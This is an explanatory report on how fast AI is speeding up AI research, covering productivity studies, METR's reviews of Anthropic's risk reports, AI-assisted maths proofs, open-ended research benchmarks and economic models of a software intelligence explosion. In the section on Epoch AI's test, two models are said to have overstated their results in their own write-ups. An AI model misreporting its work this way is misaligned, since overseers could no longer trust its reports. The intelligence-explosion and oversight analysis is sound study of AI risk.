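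Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to infer how much AI speeds up researchers from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. AI-written code may be wordier or less important, and more code helps less once coding no longer limits a researcher's progress.

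Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a strict test for larger claims. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be no worse off without any AI if its technical employees did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. A model could make programmers ten times faster at writing code and still fall well short of that. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

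### What employees believe about their own speed

In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the figures as very weak evidence, as they come partly from informal emoji votes on Slack, an office messaging service. In the formula above, a twelvefold uplift would fit an acceleration of 1.7 only if labour's power were about 0.2, which would mean that researchers' work contributed little to progress compared with computing power.

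An experiment that METR ran in early 2025 is a good reason to distrust such answers. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, relative to their estimates, but believed that it had made them 20 per cent more productive.

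The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how Claude affects its users' speed now. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant, but it was too small to explain away the Slack polls. They overstated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their true figure would still be above eight. For it to be three, they would have to be overestimating by a factor of four.

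In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers had probably gained the most from AI, so the trial probably understated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

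METR's latest study design avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes, or further trains, an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

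This is better evidence than a poll because it measures what people achieved. But it compares two models, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task also had a single, clear score, whereas a researcher's job includes deciding which problems to work on.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's own records also point to rapid change. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, but that share does not directly measure speed. If all the tasks were the same length and Claude did its share instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the tasks that people still lead.

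Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports the eightfold increase in code but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports two further results. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly defined coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. This does not mean a company can train its models 52 times faster, because experts have already spent years working on its real training code.

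The closest comparison from another company is the slight speed-up that OpenAI reported in November. The difference may be because Anthropic gets more from its models, was catching up with its rivals, or uses an index that exaggerates its progress. OpenAI's result is a reason not to assume that METR's figure applies to the whole industry. OpenAI nevertheless says it is making "strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

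Google has disclosed less. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code, but neither that figure nor Pichai's remarks to investors gives a rate of progress. A joint statement reproduced by Clark warns that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Its signatories include people from Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, so it is useful evidence of what insiders expect, though not of how fast they are moving now.

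### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's public claims on this subject. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey was small and asked coarse questions, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

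In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had also become less confident in this assessment, because its tests no longer captured further increases in ability, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

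The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

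### Criticisms and replies

The removal of evidence is the most serious weakness. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full reply. In it, McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

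The second reason deserves some weight, because a detailed account of what works could well speed up Anthropic's competitors. But it does not rule out showing the evidence in confidence to people who answer to the public. Mowshowitz suggests Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Even the full report might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

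METR also depends on the companies it assesses for access. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. But METR publicly disclosed the cancelled check and criticised the August report, which an evaluator anxious to please would probably have avoided. It is harder to tell whether METR's headline finding would please Anthropic, because rapid progress alarms regulators but attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

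Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. If that normal pace was 20 per cent above the measured one, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high, but it also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

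Finally, AECI consists of tasks that a person or program can clearly specify and mark. METR agrees that this focus may exaggerate progress, but it also found that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. It limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader work. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, also raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on those benchmarks relative to Epoch AI's independent ones.

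## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over to open-ended work

AI models have improved fastest on tasks that a program can grade, especially in mathematics and programming, and are much weaker on tasks that only a person can judge. The gap is closing quickly for commissioned jobs such as freelance projects. There is little evidence yet that it is closing for original research, which matters more to forecasts of superintelligence by 2030.

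### Why automatic checks help models learn

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it needs a way to identify them. In the standard method, people label the correct answers. Physics World describes how, in mathematics, human labelers could be replaced by proof assistants, programs that check every logical step. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

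Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in every 100 attempts, and its developer has it try 1,000 times. A proof checker rewards only the ten correct attempts. If the task is instead to write a business plan, with the same success rate, the judge might accept 90 per cent of the good plans but also 5 per cent of the bad ones. It would then reward nine good plans and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15 per cent of the plans the model learns to repeat would be good, and the rest would be bad plans that happened to impress the judge.

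Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability. It attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which developers first trained on problems with checkable answers.

Forecasts of superintelligence within five years depend on skill at checkable problems carrying over first to all of AI research, including choosing what to try, and then to jobs like law or management, where no program can check the answer.

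### What AI and people each did in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that even the best arrangement has only slightly more such pairs than points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have far more. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that people had supplied the question and nine outside mathematicians verified the answer.

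The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. It had been open for about 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had proved that this can happen. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the company began with nearly 100 agents on a related problem, the Euler equations, and then put about 10,000 on Navier–Stokes. Those agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century.

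OpenAI's staff chose the targets, and may have had more help from other people than they knew. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's statement that it started work after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says its agents never saw their work. But KSL reported that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the two researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models.

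Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force and other forces. In 2026, OpenAI's models proved that the theory is mathematically well defined, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. They finished a proof in ordinary language on 9 September and a Lean version on 16 October, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, for *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. On that view, the models contributed much skilled labour in a direction a person had already found.

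A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still had to decide whether OpenAI's proof established the right result. OpenAI asked a committee of five physicists to assess it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official prize description excludes this kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties of the theory.

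The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude improved on a longstanding result about how many of the other zeros must lie on the line, raising the proven share from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

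Three months later Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem since his student days, succeeded with an internal version of Claude. According to his account, reproduced in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. Claude had also improved between August and November, so comparing the two attempts does not show how much his guidance mattered.

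The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was valid and proved the correct statement. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove.

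Few people expected this pace. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Williams also counts 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October.

### Proof and the rest of mathematics

People chose all four of these questions. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing questions well is a different skill from answering them, and perhaps a deeper one. More possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would make no useful progress by working through them in order. Mathematicians somehow go almost directly to the interesting ones.

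Ord ranks the invention of whole new fields higher still. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Ord has seen very little evidence that AI can do either kind of work. Developers also have no good test of whether a question is worth asking, so they can't reliably reward AI for asking good ones during training. Ord thinks this limit could disappear very quickly.

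Patel's reply, that AI solved a Millennium problem without these abilities, has grown stronger since, because many mathematicians had expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new mathematics. But whoever solves a famous problem doesn't have to judge whether the answer matters, because other people already have. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that mathematicians prize open problems partly because a solution is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting.

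AI research has few such lists. A company can measure whether an idea improves a model, as Patel stresses, but it cannot afford to test every idea. Patel is probably right that an AI researcher needs less of the ability Ord describes than a great mathematician does, but experiments would have to show how much less.

### Tests of open-ended work

Even in programming, an automatic check can miss much of what matters. According to METR's *Notes*, in March 2026 METR looked at code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. At that rate, a model that passes 80 per cent of such tests would do useful work 40 per cent of the time.

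*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

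The increase is strong evidence that progress extends beyond problems with automatic checks. An agent would score at least 50 per cent if its work were as good as a professional's on average and judges chose between them at random, so the best agent is not far from that level. But the score does not show whether the other 59 per cent of its work was almost good enough or useless, which would matter to a client. A freelance project also starts with a brief, in which the client has already decided what to make, much as Erdős had already decided which questions to ask.

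Research gives the agent more of those decisions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who knew the work well, rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, since agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail both in a quarter of such studies. The agents' success at the engineering but not the research is more informative than the number of failures.

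In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tests the ability most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Researchers had recently invented a better training method, and Epoch AI asked two models that had not seen it to invent one as good. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

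This task had a measurable result, so the lack of an automatic check does not explain the failure. The models could test how well an idea worked, but did not come up with one good enough. That counts against the view that AI research is mostly a matter of trying many things and measuring the results. However, the evidence covers only one method and two models, and a company could spend far more on experiments than Epoch AI did. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such methods.

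### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted measure of progress towards longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in a collection of more than a hundred, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve. In simplified form, the chance of success is

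1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR's latest published figures, from 8 May 2026, are for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 50 per cent horizon is best read as roughly 16 hours or more.

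The two figures imply a large difference between occasional and dependable success. With h at 16 hours, a b of about 0.84 puts the 80 per cent point at 3.1 hours. The same curve gives a 32 per cent chance of success on a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, and reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The four-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, but it helps to explain why a model with a horizon of two working days still needs supervision.

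*METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. That is about a tenfold rise each year instead of a threefold one. Readers replied that the 80 per cent horizons had risen more slowly than the 50 per cent ones, and that some of the recent jump could be measurement error.

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks in it. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the model's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.5 months, so the measurement could not distinguish between models that far apart.

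Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. Attempting each of 50 month-long tasks once would take one person about four years of work. The tasks must also be hard to split up, because a task made of a thousand separate one-hour problems only tests skill at one-hour problems. Even then, they would probably be tidier than real jobs. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

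### Whether discoveries have sped up

Another approach is to count real-world discoveries instead of using tests. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records from software security, mathematics and algorithm design, and examined whether the pace of discovery changed around the start of 2026. The clearest change was in reports of security flaws, including in cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

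| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

AI accounts for much of the rise in recorded flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, but is credited with few of those in Firefox and Microsoft's products. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers had exploited rose only slightly.

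METR found some acceleration in mathematics, though the evidence was weak. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians compiled before 2026. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. This part of the study is already out of date, because the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs came later.

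METR examined seven records of progress in algorithms, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of commercial optimisation software, and found no clear acceleration. Nearly all of these can be scored automatically, so checkability alone does not guarantee rapid discovery. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding security flaws, that some problems may suit models better than others, or that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy is especially plausible for methods of training AI. The public record therefore provides little evidence that AI is speeding up algorithm design, but it does not rule out large gains inside the companies.

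### How wide the gap is now

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work, but there is no common scale on which to measure it, and models have clearly improved at both. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of matching a professional rose from about 1:39 to 0.7:1 over 13 months, a factor of 27. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would match professionals on more than 50 per cent of projects in early 2027 and 90 per cent around September that year. This trend rests on only two points, so it deserves little trust, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. Still, anyone who expects AI to remain unable to do commissioned digital work for decades has to explain why this increase should stop.

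There is no trend to extrapolate for models' performance on original research. Epoch AI's test has produced only one uncontaminated round of results, and once a new method is published, it can't be used to test later models. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment predates the strongest current models, which may already do better, though nobody has shown this publicly.

A convincing test would use perhaps 20 training methods that researchers had invented but not yet published. Agents would start with the same information and computing budget as the researchers, work without human guidance, and have to match the researchers' gains on at least half of the methods. Experts who did not know which reports came from AI would also have to accept the agents' reports as often as the researchers'. Success would show that AI can supply the ideas in AI research as well as the labour, as the forecasts for 2027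 require. It would not show that AI could pose the next Riemann hypothesis, but Patel's argument does not require that ability.

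## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

Even if AI could do all of AI research, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In a simple model economists use to weigh these two effects, some current parameter estimates imply an intelligence explosion, while others imply a burst of progress that fades.

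### A model of research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can do twice as much AI work on the same chips. Let R be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 76 per cent (2^−0.4) of its previous level unless effort rises. The parameter λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is normally below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

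While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. The formula then becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, λ−β is 0.2, and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. An endless series of doublings would then take only about 7.7 times as long as the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …). If the values are swapped, λ−β is −0.2 and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so AI still improves AI, but more and more slowly.

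| If the first doubling takes three months | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 10.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 17 months | 5 years |
| Endless doublings | 23 months | Never complete |

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, or equivalently when λ−β is positive, but the size of λ−β determines how sharply it accelerates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32 for software, so r is 1.25. Even so, each doubling is only about 5 per cent shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about 19 times as long as the first.

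In the accelerating case, the equation makes efficiency infinite after 23 months, which is impossible. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert, so software must have some limit. Each round of improvement also takes time, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero. If every round took three months, and successive rounds multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in a year. That growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Ord expects the real process to depart from the equation before the infinite point, though the equation could still describe a very large rise until then.

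The model also accounts only for the number of AI workers, not for gains in their intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since a company could use the same research to make its AI more intelligent. But the model may overstate the effect of adding workers, because unlimited copies of an old AI system such as GPT-2 would probably achieve little.

### Estimates of diminishing returns

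Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast an area of software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubles 1.4 times while effort doubles once, r is 1.4.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test they run. Epoch AI estimates its r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For the American economy, r is only about 0.3, so software would have to be unusually favourable for an explosion to occur.

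Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise for language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI as between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

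Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they stress how limited the data are. Two of them, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already argued this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), so the newer paper is not a fully independent check.

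Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more doubtful about their own numbers in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Language models use ideas from computer vision, for example, but a count of papers on language leaves out the work behind those ideas. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, and including them would raise r. A bigger worry is that Jones designed the model for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it where they grow a thousandfold in a few years.

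### When research needs experiments as well as ideas

This section has so far treated research effort as thinking alone, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. More thinking can reduce the computing power they need, for instance by helping them choose and design better experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking and computing power can replace each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require for different values of σ.

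| How well thinking replaces computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | λ × labour's share of research is greater than β |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would let human researchers alone produce an explosion. So if σ is below 1, the process almost certainly does not lead to one.

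The middle case is also unfavourable. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending at the leading companies goes on computing power, leaving one third for labour. That cuts every estimate of r to a third, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

AI research that feeds on itself could speed up progress enormously even if the acceleration eventually stops. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83, at which thinking and experiments are rather poor substitutes for each other. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most.

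Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. Their first method, which uses raw computing power, put σ at 2.58, because the companies bought much more computing power per employee as calculations became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If that estimate is right, thinking can easily replace computing power, and an intelligence explosion is possible.

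Their second method counts experiments nearly as large as the company's leading model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. If the companies still ran as many of these experiments, they presumably needed them. This method gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

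The second method is closer to the real question if small experiments are a poor guide to what works at full size. But Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of research computing, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, when they needed to observe how that number changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Both results are also weak evidence because there were only 27 observations in all.

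Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill propose testing how much discoveries depend on computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They acknowledge that a test at the largest scale would need as much computing power as a leading model, which only a few companies could supply.

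### Davidson's model of a software-only explosion

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has built the best-known model of how large such an explosion might be. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and assume that nobody pauses to check safety or understand the results. They also assume that software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months and has caused half of all AI progress.

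The first input is the immediate jump in speed. If thinking and computing power matter equally, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers, with λ at 0.6, multiplies that by 30^0.3, or 2.8, making research about 15 times as fast overall. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a factor of 10 when asked about the total speed-up directly, and 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

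The second input is r, which they reach by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision:

| Adjustment | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
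| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are large and nearly cancel out. Without the doubling for more capable models, the same steps would give about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. The doubling therefore decides the result, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

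The last main input is how far software can improve. A person's learning up to the age of 30 takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and training the first automated researchers might take 10²⁸. Training could therefore become roughly ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. Better data and learning methods could then make it more efficient still. Allowing for uncertainty at both stages, Davidson and Houlden put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, and call this a massive uncertainty.

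Thousands of simulations with different inputs give about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years' AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' progress. The chance that progress is faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario is roughly 20 per cent. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away if a software-only explosion happens.

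Much of this comes from the initial jump. With every input at its median, the first doubling of software takes 11 days, and the equations give about 26 doublings in the first year. That equals 6.5 years of recent software progress, or a little over three years of AI progress overall. If the pace stayed at eight times the old pace, there would be 32 doublings, equal to four years of AI progress. In the median case, the feedback loop therefore adds nothing over the full year. Progress speeds up for about three months, then slows as software nears its limits. Runs that reach ten years of progress in one year need a large initial jump, a high r or distant limits, and usually more than one of these.

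### Measuring the loop while people are still in it

Davidson and Houlden's main model begins after full automation. Nine economists and METR researchers, among them Tom Cunningham and Whitfill, instead ask whether today's partly automated research could already sustain its own acceleration. Their paper first came out in July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

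- the return to research, which is the same r as before
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips. In the simpler model, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two links multiply to 1 and whether progress accelerates depends only on r. AI's contribution may be weaker while people still do part of the work.

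Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the third link at 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, the second link must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 per cent, which is below the 15 per cent required.

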